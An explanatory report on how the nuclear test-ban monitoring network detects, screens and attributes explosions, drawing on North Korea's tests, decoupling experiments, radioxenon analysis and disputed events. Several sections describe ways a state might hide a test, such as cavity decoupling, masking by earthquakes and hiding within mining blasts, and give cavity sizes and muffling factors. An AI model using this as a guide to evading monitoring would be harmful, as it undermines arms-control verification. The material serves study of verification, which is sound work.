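The comparison of magnitudes shows how a standard statistical method can go wrong. Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, begin by assuming that an event is an explosion, for which they expect Ms to be 1.4 lower than mb. They then calculate how far the measurements depart from that expectation:

*Z* = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/*n*),

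where *n* is the number of stations. The 0.1 represents noise at individual stations, which matters less as more stations contribute. The 0.15 represents error in the model itself. All the stations share that error, so adding more of them does not reduce it.

North Korea's 2009 test had an Ms of 3.69 and an mb of 4.62, with 27 stations contributing. Ms minus mb was −0.93, which gives a *Z* of about 1.2. An explosion would produce a value at least this high about 12 per cent of the time, so the result is no reason to rule one out. The formula in common use did not allow properly for the shared error and gave a probability of practically zero, which would have ruled out an explosion even though North Korea had declared a nuclear test.

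The formula was only part of the problem. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* reports that North Korea's first three tests all produced stronger surface waves than other explosions of similar mb. The magnitude comparison is empirical, and seismologists do not fully understand the physics behind it. A rule that works at the old test sites may therefore work less well at a new one.

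Researchers also have few known explosions on which to check any such rule. In *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC*, Fisk, Bottone and colleagues (2000) applied an early set of screening tests to more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997, two of which were Chinese nuclear tests. They added 93 older explosions from Nevada and Semipalatinsk. Recognising all 95 explosions would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a method misses fewer than about three in a hundred.

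### Why small error rates produce many suspects

Suppose that the IDC lists 35,000 harmless events and one nuclear test in a year, and that the analysis always flags the test as suspicious. The table shows how the number of false suspects depends on the share of harmless events that the analysis flags by mistake.

| Harmless events flagged | False suspects in a year | Chance that a flagged event is the test |
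|---|---|---|
| 14% | 4,900 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 350 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 3.5 | 22% |
| 0.001% | 0.35 | 74% |

The first row is close to the share of events that the automatic tests examine but do not identify as harmless. The real situation is worse than the table suggests, because most years have no nuclear test.

Two tests that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless events would both flag only 0.01 per cent of them if their errors were independent. In practice the errors tend to coincide. A small event recorded by few stations will have an uncertain depth and weak surface waves, so both tests fail for the same reason.

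Location helps more. If only 50 of the 35,000 events happen near known test sites, a 1 per cent error rate produces one false suspect there every two years, which specialists can easily study in detail. A state could avoid this extra scrutiny by testing somewhere new, but it would have to prepare the site without anyone noticing.

For example, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, studied an earthquake of mb 4.8 near China's Lop Nor test site. An explosion of that magnitude in hard rock would have a yield of about 3 kilotons. The researchers located the earthquake together with historical nuclear tests whose positions were well known, and placed it about 25 km north-west of the test tunnels. The rock movement that best explained the waves was mostly two blocks sliding past each other on a fault, with little of the outward push that an explosion gives.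 They estimated a depth of 20 to 25 km, which was supported by echoes recorded in Alaska. The signals also resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

Any one of these findings might be doubted on its own, but together they make a strong case for an earthquake. The analysis depended on good recordings from several regions, which a much smaller event, such as the disputed one near Lop Nor in June 2020, does not produce.

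### Explosions hidden by earthquakes

An earthquake can also hide an explosion by covering its signal. In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that this was not an effective way to hide one. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, tested that conclusion at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

Very few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, so researchers made their own by scaling down real recordings of explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones and adding them to data from an IMS seismic array. The added signal overlapped with an earthquake in some cases and only with ordinary noise in others. A computer then searched for the signal by comparing the data with the recording of the original explosion, which is among the most sensitive methods available.

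*Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (Seismological Society of America, 2025) reports that a computer detected a shallow 1.7-ton explosion 97 per cent of the time in ordinary noise, but only 37 per cent of the time when an earthquake occurred within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 km away. In swarms of small earthquakes, whose overlapping signals can hide one another, the detection rate fell from 92 to 16 per cent.

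These results matter mostly for very small tests. An explosion of 1.7 tons is about 300 times smaller than the 500 tonnes that CTBTO gives as the network's capability. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025) adds that an explosion can stay hidden only if it is too small for more than one array to detect and leaks no radioactive material. The tester would also need an earthquake at the right moment, although an aftershock sequence offers many opportunities. Carmichael noted that newer instruments have revealed more small earthquakes around North Korea's test sites than seismologists had realised.

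*Interactive event detection assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows the network's detection capability for any chosen region and period, so analysts can check how much an earthquake has reduced it.

### Radioactive gas from hospitals' suppliers

Radioxenon can show that an explosion was nuclear, but civil industry also releases it. PNNL, an American government laboratory, reports that the IMS detects radioxenon from civil sources every day.

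Most of this xenon background comes from a handful of plants that make medical isotopes, according to *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon background* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018). The plants release xenon when they dissolve irradiated uranium to extract materials for hospital scans. Nuclear power stations and research reactors would still produce a significant background even if the isotope plants greatly reduced their emissions.

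Analysts try to distinguish these sources by the proportions of the four forms of xenon. In a reactor that runs for months, the longer-lived forms accumulate, while the short-lived ones decay about as fast as they form. An explosion makes its fission products all at once, so its gas contains more xenon-133m and xenon-135, relative to xenon-133, than gas from a power reactor. Isotope plants are harder to rule out because they irradiate uranium only briefly and process it soon afterwards, which can make their gas resemble an explosion's.

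Kalinowski (2025), in *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities*, found that when a release from an isotope plant contains xenon-131m, its isotope proportions differ from those expected after an explosion. Simulations had not predicted this difference. It is useful only if the station can measure xenon-131m, and explosions produce relatively little of it. Fixed cut-offs also have exceptions. One screening rule flags a ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m above 2, but *Applications in nuclear explosion monitoring using predictive source models for radioxenon discharges* shows some civil releases above that level.

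The method also weakens with time, because the two shortest-lived forms soon decay and leave only the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133. Auer and Prior report that in April 2013 a station at Takasaki in Japan collected gas in which this ratio pointed to fission 50 days earlier. That was consistent with North Korea's test in February. But seismologists had already established the date of the explosion, so analysts could check the gas against a known date.

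Weather models provide a further check. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* applied one to 57 measurements from four stations over 11 days in April 2013. It included samples without xenon, which help rule out places from which a plume would have reached the station. Ideally, the analysis would also subtract the xenon from civil sources from every sample, but those sources are not always all known, and the subtraction is difficult even when they are.

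Better information about civil emissions would make them easier to subtract. Six isotope producers have pledged since 2013 to reduce their emissions and share data about them. The STAX project installs monitors in the chimneys of participating plants and, according to Metz (2025) in *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)*, shares the readings with national data centres. The CTBTO has also been measuring the background with three mobile systems in Japan, the last of which began operating at Fukuoka in January 2025.

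The Belgian National Data Centre's *Summary of activities in 2023* describes a review of 463 measurements of radioactive particles that the IDC had flagged. Most were irrelevant to the treaty, and none of the rest clearly indicated a nuclear explosion. The Belgian analysts also found six xenon samples with unusual amounts or proportions and attributed them "most likely" to the civil background. Xenon analysis can reduce a daily stream of detections to a few odd cases, but it cannot always prove where the gas came from. Xenon evidence is much more persuasive when a suspicious seismic event provides a time and place.

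### Who could have done it

Once analysts have identified a nuclear explosion on land, they can usually attribute it to the government of the country where it took place. The IMS narrowed the location of North Korea's 2013 test to an area of about 180 square kilometres, well inside the country. Governments control their own territory, and a test requires fissile material, a working device and usually a deep shaft or tunnel. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested them since the treaty opened for signature in 1996.

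Location is much less informative at sea. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the remote ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces such a flash because its shock wave briefly blocks the fireball's light, then becomes transparent. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not nuclear and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite, throwing off debris that reflected sunlight. Other American government scientists and intelligence analysts thought it was a nuclear test.

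Suspicion fell mainly on Israel and South Africa, but neither has acknowledged a test, and the American government has never publicly settled the question. Very few states could have carried out a test at the time, but that did not help much because a ship from any of them could have reached that part of the ocean.

The IMS did not exist in 1979. Today its hydrophones, infrasound stations and particle samplers would have a good chance of showing whether such a flash was nuclear and where it happened. To identify the state responsible, governments would still need other evidence, such as records of ships and aircraft or intelligence about weapons programmes. Auer and Prior explain that, under very favourable conditions, xenon gas can show whether a device used uranium or plutonium, but this may not identify the state because several nuclear-armed states have both.

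## Experiments: trial explosions, muffling and inspection exercises

Seismologists can check a yield formula, or a rule for telling explosions from earthquakes, only against explosions whose size and position they already know. Most of these were tests that weapon designers carried out for their own purposes. Scientists have also set off explosions purely to learn how well they could detect them, and some of the earliest tested muffling, a way to cheat on a test ban.

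### Two nuclear explosions in a salt dome

In 1959 physicists suggested that a state could hide an underground test by firing the device inside a large cavity instead of packing it tightly into the rock. Seismologists call this decoupling. The decoupling factor is how many times weaker the cavity makes the device's seismic signal.

Chemical explosions in salt, code-named Cowboy, soon confirmed the principle. *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, a study by the American research institute RAND, estimated that an explosion in a salt cavity would produce a seismic signal 300 times weaker than a tightly packed explosion in Nevada's volcanic rock. It concluded that the monitoring network then under discussion in Geneva would probably be unable to detect a 20-kiloton explosion in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed.

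The United States then tried the method with nuclear devices. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site* reports that an explosion called Salmon released 5.3 kilotons on 22 October 1964, about 826 metres down in a salt dome, a large body of salt that has pushed up through the rock around it. The explosion left a cavity roughly 33 metres across. On 3 December 1966, engineers hung a second device, Sterling, inside this cavity and fired it with a yield of 380 tonnes. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) compares Sterling's seismic waves with Salmon's and with those of a chemical charge of about two tons in a nearby drill hole. The chemical charge showed what waves a small, tightly packed explosion produced in the same salt.

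The National Research Council puts the decoupling factor at 72, give or take 8, so Sterling shook the ground about as much as a 5-tonne packed explosion. A calculation made just before the test had predicted a factor of 125.

The Soviet Union carried out a similar pair of explosions at a depth of 987 metres at Azgir in Kazakhstan. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* dates them to December 1971 and March 1976. The first had a yield of 64 kilotons and a magnitude of mb 6.06. The second, of 8 to 10 kilotons, took place in the cavity left by the first and measured mb 4.06, so its signal was 100 times weaker. At the same depth the signal is roughly proportional to the yield, so a packed explosion of 0.64 kilotons would have produced the same signal. Dividing the real yield by 0.64 gives a decoupling factor of about 12 to 15.

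The factor was much lower than Sterling's because the cavity was too small for such a large device. Later computer models, adjusted to reproduce the Sterling result, gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir. A tester who relied on them would have produced a signal about four times stronger than expected. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the 1976 explosion.

The table shows the main measurements and how large a one-kiloton explosion would appear at each factor.

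| Explosion | Surroundings | Yield | Decoupling factor | Apparent size of one kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, 1966 | Salt | 380 tonnes | About 72 | 14 tonnes |
| Azgir, 1976 | Salt, with too small a cavity | 8–10 kilotons | 12–15 | 67–83 tonnes |
| Chemical charges | Hard rock | Up to about 10 tonnes | 20–40 | 25–50 tonnes |

The estimate for hard rock is the least certain because it comes entirely from chemical charges, some of only a few pounds. A chemical explosive packs its energy much less densely than a nuclear device, and researchers do not know exactly how to convert results from chemical explosions into nuclear equivalents.

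### Why a cavity muffles the signal

When a nuclear device packed into rock explodes, it melts and crushes the rock around it, and the outward push generates strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy heats and compresses the gas inside, which spreads the force over a wide area of wall. For a one-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity 50 metres across and a kilometre down, the gas reaches up to 100 times atmospheric pressure. That is about half the pressure from the overlying rock, so the walls flex and spring back instead of breaking.

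An explosion that leaves the rock undamaged in this way is "fully decoupled". It still produces seismic waves, and a larger cavity would not weaken them further.

The muffling also varies with frequency. Calculations for a fully decoupled 10-kiloton explosion give a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only 15 at 10 hertz. For one kiloton, the factor falls to 30 at about 15 hertz and to 10 at about 25. Where the rock carries high frequencies well, as in most of Russia and all of North Korea, nearby stations often record vibrations up to 20 hertz. A few stations just across the border are therefore more likely to detect a muffled test than many distant ones.

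### What limits the method

The main obstacle to decoupling is the size of the cavity, because its volume has to grow roughly in proportion to the yield. A sphere 50 metres across holds about 65,000 cubic metres. Digging it in granite would produce about 175,000 tonnes of rock, which the tester would have to remove and hide from satellites. Salt is easier to dissolve than to dig, but each cubic metre takes about seven cubic metres of fresh water, so the same cavity would need about 460,000 cubic metres of water. The tester would also have to dispose of the brine. The National Research Council reports general agreement that decoupling is impractical above 10 kilotons.

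A cavity left by an old nuclear explosion needs no digging, but that explosion must have been 14 to 20 times larger than the one the cavity can fully muffle. The positions of all the suitable Soviet cavities are public. Those large enough for a one-kiloton explosion are in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, outside Russia's control. Salt regions also tend to have few earthquakes, so any seismic event there attracts attention.

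Many states lack the right geology. North Korea has no known salt deposits, and none of the Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani test sites has salt thick enough for a big cavity. A tester at these sites would have to use hard rock, where cracks and faults make such a cavity harder to build and its behaviour harder to predict.

Another problem with muffling a test in a cavity is that more gas may leak out, which would increase the chance that a xenon station detects it. A packed explosion melts some of the rock around it, and testers learned over decades how to contain its products. In a cavity the rock does not melt, and the National Research Council considers leaks far more likely. The Mississippi salt held everything in, but cracks in hard rock do not close again as they can in salt.

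A tester cannot be sure beforehand how well a cavity will muffle an explosion. The device might yield more than planned and overload the cavity, or the rock might respond differently from the model. Because of this uncertainty, the National Research Council advises monitors to assume that a cavity in hard rock could muffle the signal by a factor of up to 40, but thinks that a state anxious not to be caught would count on only 10 to 20 and stay below 500 tonnes.

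A 500-tonne test muffled by a factor of 10 to 20 would produce the seismic signal of a 25- to 50-tonne explosion. That is below the IMS's threshold even in well-covered parts of Asia and Europe, but above the American network's threshold of about 20 tonnes. The National Research Council's confidence that muffled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons would be found therefore rests partly on national stations that the treaty does not provide.

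Firing the device during a large mining blast was the only other method of hiding an underground test that the National Research Council thought deserved serious discussion. Researchers have studied this by adding recordings of single explosions to recordings of mine blasts. Mines fire their charges in sequence, so a blast using hundreds of tonnes of explosive makes much weaker waves than a single explosion of the same total size, and a large single explosion stands out. One such study found that the hidden charge should not exceed a tenth of the total. For the largest routine blasts, the council puts the limit at roughly 20 to 60 tonnes, unless the tester also digs a cavity under the mine.

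### Chemical explosions in place of nuclear ones

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and American scientists have since used chemical explosives to study detection. In the Non-Proliferation Experiment on 22 September 1993, they set off about 1,300 tonnes of blasting agent in a tunnel nearly 400 metres below a mesa in Nevada, releasing roughly one kiloton of energy. Earlier nuclear tests nearby in the same rock allowed a close comparison. The seismic waves looked so similar that scientists could not reliably use them to tell a chemical explosion from a nuclear one.

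Chemical explosives produce no fission products, so the scientists placed two harmless gases, sulphur hexafluoride and helium-3, with the charge to imitate xenon and other radioactive gases. The explosion opened no visible path to the surface, but sulphur hexafluoride appeared along a nearby fault after about 50 days and helium-3 after about 375. Falls in air pressure during storms had drawn the gases upwards. The lighter helium took longer because more of it spread sideways into the pores of the rock.

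This result influenced ideas about when and where inspectors should look for gas, and showed how little time they might have. After 50 days, only about one part in 700 of the original xenon-133 remains. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the rock, lasts longer, with a half-life of about 35 days. The gases in the tunnel could show how quickly a leak might travel, but not how much radioactive gas a real device would release or how well its owner would seal the shaft.

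A later programme, the Source Physics Experiment, investigated why explosions produce many S-waves when simple theory predicts almost none. Until seismologists know where these waves come from, they cannot be sure that the ratio of P-waves to S-waves will identify explosions at a new site. The experimenters fired six charges in granite between 2011 and 2016, and the sixth, according to Exchange Monitor, was equivalent to 2,200 kilograms of TNT at a depth of 31 metres. They fired four more in dry, loose sediment in 2018 and 2019. Using the same kind of charge in different ground let them separate the effect of the explosion from that of the geology.

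The current series, Physics Experiment 1, tests decoupling again. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes seven experiments at the Nevada site, none of which uses special nuclear material. The plan includes three underground explosions: one with the explosives packed against the rock, one partly decoupled and one fully decoupled. Other experiments release smoke and radioactive tracers into the air or send electromagnetic signals through the ground, so that researchers can test each kind of sensor separately.

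The packed explosion came first, on 18 October 2023, with a charge of 16.3 tonnes. NNSA (2023), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, said the team had added radioactive tracers to the explosives. The Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024) explains that the series is meant to compare computer simulations with measurements of ground motion, gas, sound and electromagnetic signals. According to the Arms Control Association (2023), NNSA shares the seismic data from such experiments with researchers around the world, so people outside the US government can check its models.

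On 30 September 2026 the agency set off another explosion in the same tunnel complex, this time to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. It linked the experiment to the American allegation, which China rejects, that China conducted such a test in 2020 (NNSA, 2026). Researchers recorded the explosion with seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, weather instruments and gas samplers. The announcement did not include the size of the charge or a decoupling factor. A measured factor would be valuable because nearly all the evidence for hard rock comes from much smaller charges, but it would still be difficult to convert a chemical result into a nuclear one.

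### Sharing data before there was a treaty

Even a sensitive seismometer is of limited use to other countries unless they can obtain and interpret its data. In 1976, twenty years before the test-ban treaty opened for signature, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how states could share seismic data. The group did not have to agree on whether to ban testing, so scientists from rival states could work together while their governments remained deadlocked.

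The group ran its first worldwide trial in late 1984. For two months, about 75 stations in 37 countries sent short summaries of the signals they had recorded, mainly arrival times and strengths, over the network weather services used to exchange observations. The summaries were small enough for the communications of the time, but analysts elsewhere could not check whether a station's staff had read its records correctly.

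The main phase of the second trial, from April to June 1991, therefore included the recordings themselves. Sixty stations in 34 countries took part, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed the data. Having four centres gave each side some assurance that the other could not control the results. It also added work, because the centres had to reconcile their lists of events.

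In January 1995, while negotiators were drafting the treaty, the group began a third trial with a single prototype centre near Washington. The trial already used the IMS's division into primary and auxiliary stations. The centre was running when France and China carried out their last nuclear tests, so analysts could try the system on nuclear explosions as well as earthquakes. It kept working after the treaty opened for signature, and its methods and software then moved to Vienna.

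These trials gave the negotiators a working design and years of experience with its faults before any state had to rely on it. They provided little evidence of how a government under suspicion would behave, because every participant had volunteered and none had a reason to withhold an awkward recording or disconnect a station at the critical moment.

### Rehearsing an inspection

Sensors can point to a suspicious area, but an inspection team would have to find the exact place and establish what happened there. The treaty allows the team to search up to 1,000 square kilometres. The CTBTO has rehearsed the whole process three times, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. Real inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force.

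The Jordanian exercise ran for five weeks, from 3 November to 9 December 2014, in an area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea. In the scenario, a fictional state called Maridia was under suspicion after a seismic event. More than 200 experts took part, using about 150 tonnes of equipment and 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty permits. Inspectors can start with flights and radiation surveys, then place seismometers to pick up the tiny aftershocks that follow an underground explosion as the rock settles. They can also sample the soil for xenon and argon-37, and use radar and magnetic surveys to look for buried tunnels or metal.

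The exercise showed that an international team could move this equipment into a remote area and use the techniques together. The CTBTO judged it a success but also drew up a multi-year improvement plan. Several smaller exercises followed, and CTBTO (2025) describes one in Hungary in 2024 as the final preparation for Namibia.

The Namibian exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo region, with a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the search area as about 900 square kilometres and the cost as N$150 million. The CTBTO again brought about 150 tonnes of equipment.

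CTBTO head Robert Floyd described the exercise scenario in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). International experts wrote a story about a suspected test and placed physical evidence on the ground. About 250 people from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. Some played inspectors, others officials of the inspected state, and others the governments that had asked for the inspection, so the inspectors had to negotiate as well as search.

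The organisers used no nuclear material, so the radioactive evidence had to be artificial. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) reports that the area had soil naturally rich in uranium and extended to the Rössing mine, one of the world's largest uranium mines. So inspectors had to pick out the artificial evidence where real instruments would register radiation anyway. The CTBTO had published no findings by early December, so it is too early to say how well they did.

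An exercise can reveal broken equipment, slow procedures and misunderstandings between teams, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a determined cheat. The people who planted the evidence had to make the search difficult but worthwhile, and the officials of the imaginary state could practise obstruction but had no real secret to protect. A real violator would try to delay the inspectors, remove what it could before they arrived and leave them nothing to find.

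### Checking the network while it runs

The CTBTO and its partners also use known sources to check the network in operation. In August 2009, Israeli scientists set off about 80 tonnes of explosives in the Negev desert to test the infrasound network, and in January 2011 they repeated the test with about 100 tonnes. The summer winds carried the sound west to stations in Europe, while in winter it travelled east as far as Mongolia. Because the researchers knew the exact time, place and size of each explosion, they could measure the errors in their models of the atmosphere.

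The CTBTO checks the radionuclide laboratories in a similar way. It regularly sends them samples of known radioactivity and compares their measurements with the known values. A laboratory that makes a mistake can then correct its method before it has to analyse a sample from a suspected test.

Developers of other detection systems could adopt this practice even if the threat they monitor is nothing like a nuclear explosion. They would need to release known amounts of a harmless substitute with a similar signature, under varied conditions, and count how often the sensors missed it. They would also need to repeat the trials after the system enters service, because equipment ages and the background changes. The trials work best if operators do not know when one will happen, since people watch more carefully when they expect a signal.

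Such trials measure performance only against the concealment methods that experimenters think to try. Sterling was unusually informative because its designers did what a cheat might do. But the National Research Council lists no other nuclear explosion that came close to full decoupling, so much of what seismologists know about the method still depends on one 380-tonne explosion in 1966.

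## The operating record: tests detected, false alarms and the dispute over Lop Nor

North Korea is the only country that has announced nuclear tests this century. It conducted all six at Punggye-ri, in the mountains of the north-east. The tests let researchers check the IMS against real nuclear explosions of very different sizes, which they have not been able to set off themselves since the treaty opened for signature.

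### North Korea's six tests

The table gives the IDC's magnitudes and the yields that seismologists commonly quote. Station numbers are approximate.

| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Estimated yield | IMS seismic stations | Radioxenon at IMS stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Under 1 kiloton | Over 20 | Yes, in Canada after about two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 2–5 kilotons | About 60 | None |
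| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 6–16 kilotons | Over 90 | Yes, in Japan after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 6–16 kilotons | Dozens | Nothing conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 10–25 kilotons | Over 100 | Nothing conclusive |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 100–300 kilotons | Over 100 | Nothing conclusive |

The detection of the first test is the most impressive, because the IMS was then little more than half built and the yield was below the one kiloton that the system was designed to detect.

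The yields are much less certain than the detections. Stations all over the world clearly recorded North Korea's 2017 test, but a difference of 0.2 between two agencies' magnitudes nearly doubles the estimated yield. Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* puts the test at 160 kilotons, which is also what the Semipalatinsk formula gives for the IDC's magnitude of 6.1. *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the US Geological Survey measured a magnitude of 6.3, for which the formula gives about 290 kilotons.

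Xenon was a less reliable sign of North Korea's nuclear tests than ground motion. In 2006 it reached Yellowknife in northern Canada, more than 7,000 km from the test site. The 2009 explosion was several times larger and more xenon stations were running, but none detected any, presumably because the mountain held the gas in. The case that the 2009 explosion was nuclear therefore depends on the seismic evidence, North Korea's own announcement, and how hard it would be to pack thousands of tonnes of conventional explosive into a tunnel unnoticed.

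The 2013 test at first seemed to have leaked nothing either. Then, in early April, the station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km away, detected xenon-131m and xenon-133, and a station at Ussuriysk in the Russian Far East detected smaller amounts a few days later. In the 55 days between the test and the Takasaki detection, radioactive decay had left only about 4 per cent of the original xenon-131m and about one part in 1,400 of the xenon-133. North Korean workers may have opened a sealed tunnel around that time, which would explain the delay.

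South Korean monitors reported xenon-133 after the 2017 test, but Defense One noted at the time that analysts still had to rule out other sources. The IMS made two clear detections in six tests. The National Research Council's estimate was at least half, but six tests are too few to prove the council wrong, because even if the true chance of detection were one in two, the IMS would make two or fewer detections about a third of the time.

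The largest test also changed the site. Earth Observatory of Singapore's *All Eyes and Ears* (2018) describes how researchers combined seismic and satellite data and found that the mountain top first rose, then collapsed and compacted. About eight minutes after the explosion, seismic stations recorded a second, smaller event, which seismologists attribute to the collapse. Phelan reports that scientists have counted 1,399 local earthquakes since North Korea began testing, in an area that previously had very few. Seismologists could once treat almost any event at Punggye-ri as suspicious, but now they have to distinguish a possible small test from the many earthquakes that earlier tests set off.

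### Accidents and a meteor

Underground tests reveal little about the hydrophones and infrasound stations. Most of the evidence on those comes from events that nobody planned.

The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013, three days after North Korea's third test, released roughly 500 kilotons of energy, so the infrasound network was almost certain to detect it. The detection is reassuring about large atmospheric explosions, but it is a poor guide to how well the network would detect explosions a thousand times smaller.

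A better test of sensitivity came on 15 November 2017, when the Argentine submarine San Juan disappeared in the South Atlantic with 44 people on board. Hydrophones near Ascension Island and the Crozet Islands, both thousands of kilometres away, recorded a short, sharp sound a few hours after the crew's last message. About a week later, the CTBTO gave Argentina an estimated position. Searchers found the wreck a year later, about 20 km from that position. The sound was probably the hull collapsing under pressure, so the network had located an event far weaker than a nuclear test. But analysts picked out the signal after they knew a submarine was missing and roughly where and when to look.

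On 4 August 2020 about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut. Seismometers across the region and IMS infrasound stations in Europe and Africa recorded the explosion. It is a useful check on yield estimates because investigators knew the place, the time and the quantity of material, and had video from many angles. *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (Patel, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier estimates that span a sevenfold range, from 0.2 to 1.4 kilotons. The infrasound estimate alone runs from 0.4 to 1.4 kilotons.

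Patel and colleagues then combined four kinds of evidence: seismic records from stations 100 to 500 km away, the size of the crater, radar images of damage across the city, and street photographs that an AI model had searched for broken windows and debris. Their statistical method estimates how much weight to give each kind. It gave a yield of 0.34 to 0.48 kilotons, or 12 to 17 per cent of what the ammonium nitrate could have released. The seismic records were hard to interpret because the port stands on reclaimed land and soft sediment, which carry an explosion's energy into the ground very differently from the hard rock of a test site. The yield was close to the 500 tonnes that CTBTO gives as the network's capability. Analysts studying a secret test of that size would have no crater or street photographs to correct the seismic estimate.

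### Tests that nobody announces

In October 2025 the CTBTO said that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" and pointed to the six declared tests of this century. Six detections out of six cannot support such a broad claim. Even if secret tests were like North Korea's declared ones, a network that missed 39 per cent of them would have a 5 per cent chance of detecting six in a row. Secret tests would probably be different, because North Korea wanted the world to know about its explosions. It used a site that seismologists were already watching, and all but the first test were well above the network's detection threshold.

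On 13 May 1998, two days after a larger test, India announced that it had fired two more devices with a combined yield of 0.8 kilotons. Seismologists found no signal from them, even at a station in neighbouring Pakistan. The IMS was still being assembled, and many seismologists suspect that the devices yielded much less than India said. But without the announcement, seismologists would not have known that they had missed a test.

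To count the events the network missed, researchers need a second list that does not depend on it. Pennington and Price had fuller regional catalogues for earthquakes. For secret nuclear tests, the only possible equivalent is intelligence, which governments seldom publish. The operating record can therefore show that the IMS detects open tests of about a kiloton and above. For smaller or better-hidden tests, the most informative cases are those in which somebody alleged a test and others checked the claim.

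### The Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the treaty, seismic stations recorded an event of about mb 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union had tested many of its largest weapons. American intelligence had already seen what looked like test preparations at the site. The first rough location was consistent with the test site, and some American analysts thought the seismic waves looked like an explosion's. The United States asked Russia for an explanation, and by the end of the month American newspapers were reporting a suspected Russian nuclear test. Russia said the event was an earthquake.

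The accusation weakened as more data came in. Using records from more stations, seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 km south-east of the test site. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim, seismologists at Columbia University, compared its P-waves and S-waves at a station in northern Finland with those from a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. The 1997 event had much stronger S-waves relative to its P-waves than the test did, as earthquakes normally do. Norwegian seismologists also found a second, much smaller event from nearly the same place about four hours later, which looked like an aftershock.

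The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the case. In November 1997 the agency announced that the panel had concluded the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site. The panel did not regard the seismic data as absolute proof of an earthquake. Its conclusion rested mainly on the event's location, since a nuclear test under the open sea would have been strange and would probably have left radioactive debris and a strong underwater sound.

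The activity on Novaya Zemlya was real, and Russia acknowledged carrying out experiments there that it said involved no nuclear yield. Analysts mistakenly linked that activity to an unrelated tremor at about the same time. Such mistakes are most likely at a site analysts are already watching for other reasons.

### The disputed xenon of 2010

The second dispute began when four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon gas or its decay products between 13 and 23 May 2010, in air that had passed over North Korea a few days before. In 2012 the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer argued in the journal *Science & Global Security* that the measurements pointed to secret North Korean tests that spring, with yields of perhaps 50 to 200 tonnes. He later focused on a single test on about 11 May.

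Barium-140 was important to De Geer's case. It forms when xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of about 14 seconds, decays. Barium in the air without the other particles that fission produces suggested that gas had escaped within a minute or so of a sudden burst of fission and left the solid debris behind. Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140 at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gave De Geer an approximate date for the burst. North Korea had also announced on 12 May that its scientists had achieved nuclear fusion, although few foreign experts believed it.

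No seismic station had reported an explosion. David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards looked for one that routine processing might have missed, using waveform cross-correlation. This method takes the recording of a known event as a template and slides it along the record of a later period. At each position a computer calculates

*C* = Σ *s*ᵢ*t*ᵢ / √(Σ *s*ᵢ² Σ *t*ᵢ²),

where *t* is the template and *s* is the stretch of record beside it. If the two have exactly the same shape, *C* is 1, however much weaker the new signal is. If they are unrelated, it is close to 0. Explosions in the same place produce similar wiggles, so the computer can find a signal that an analyst would not see in the noise.

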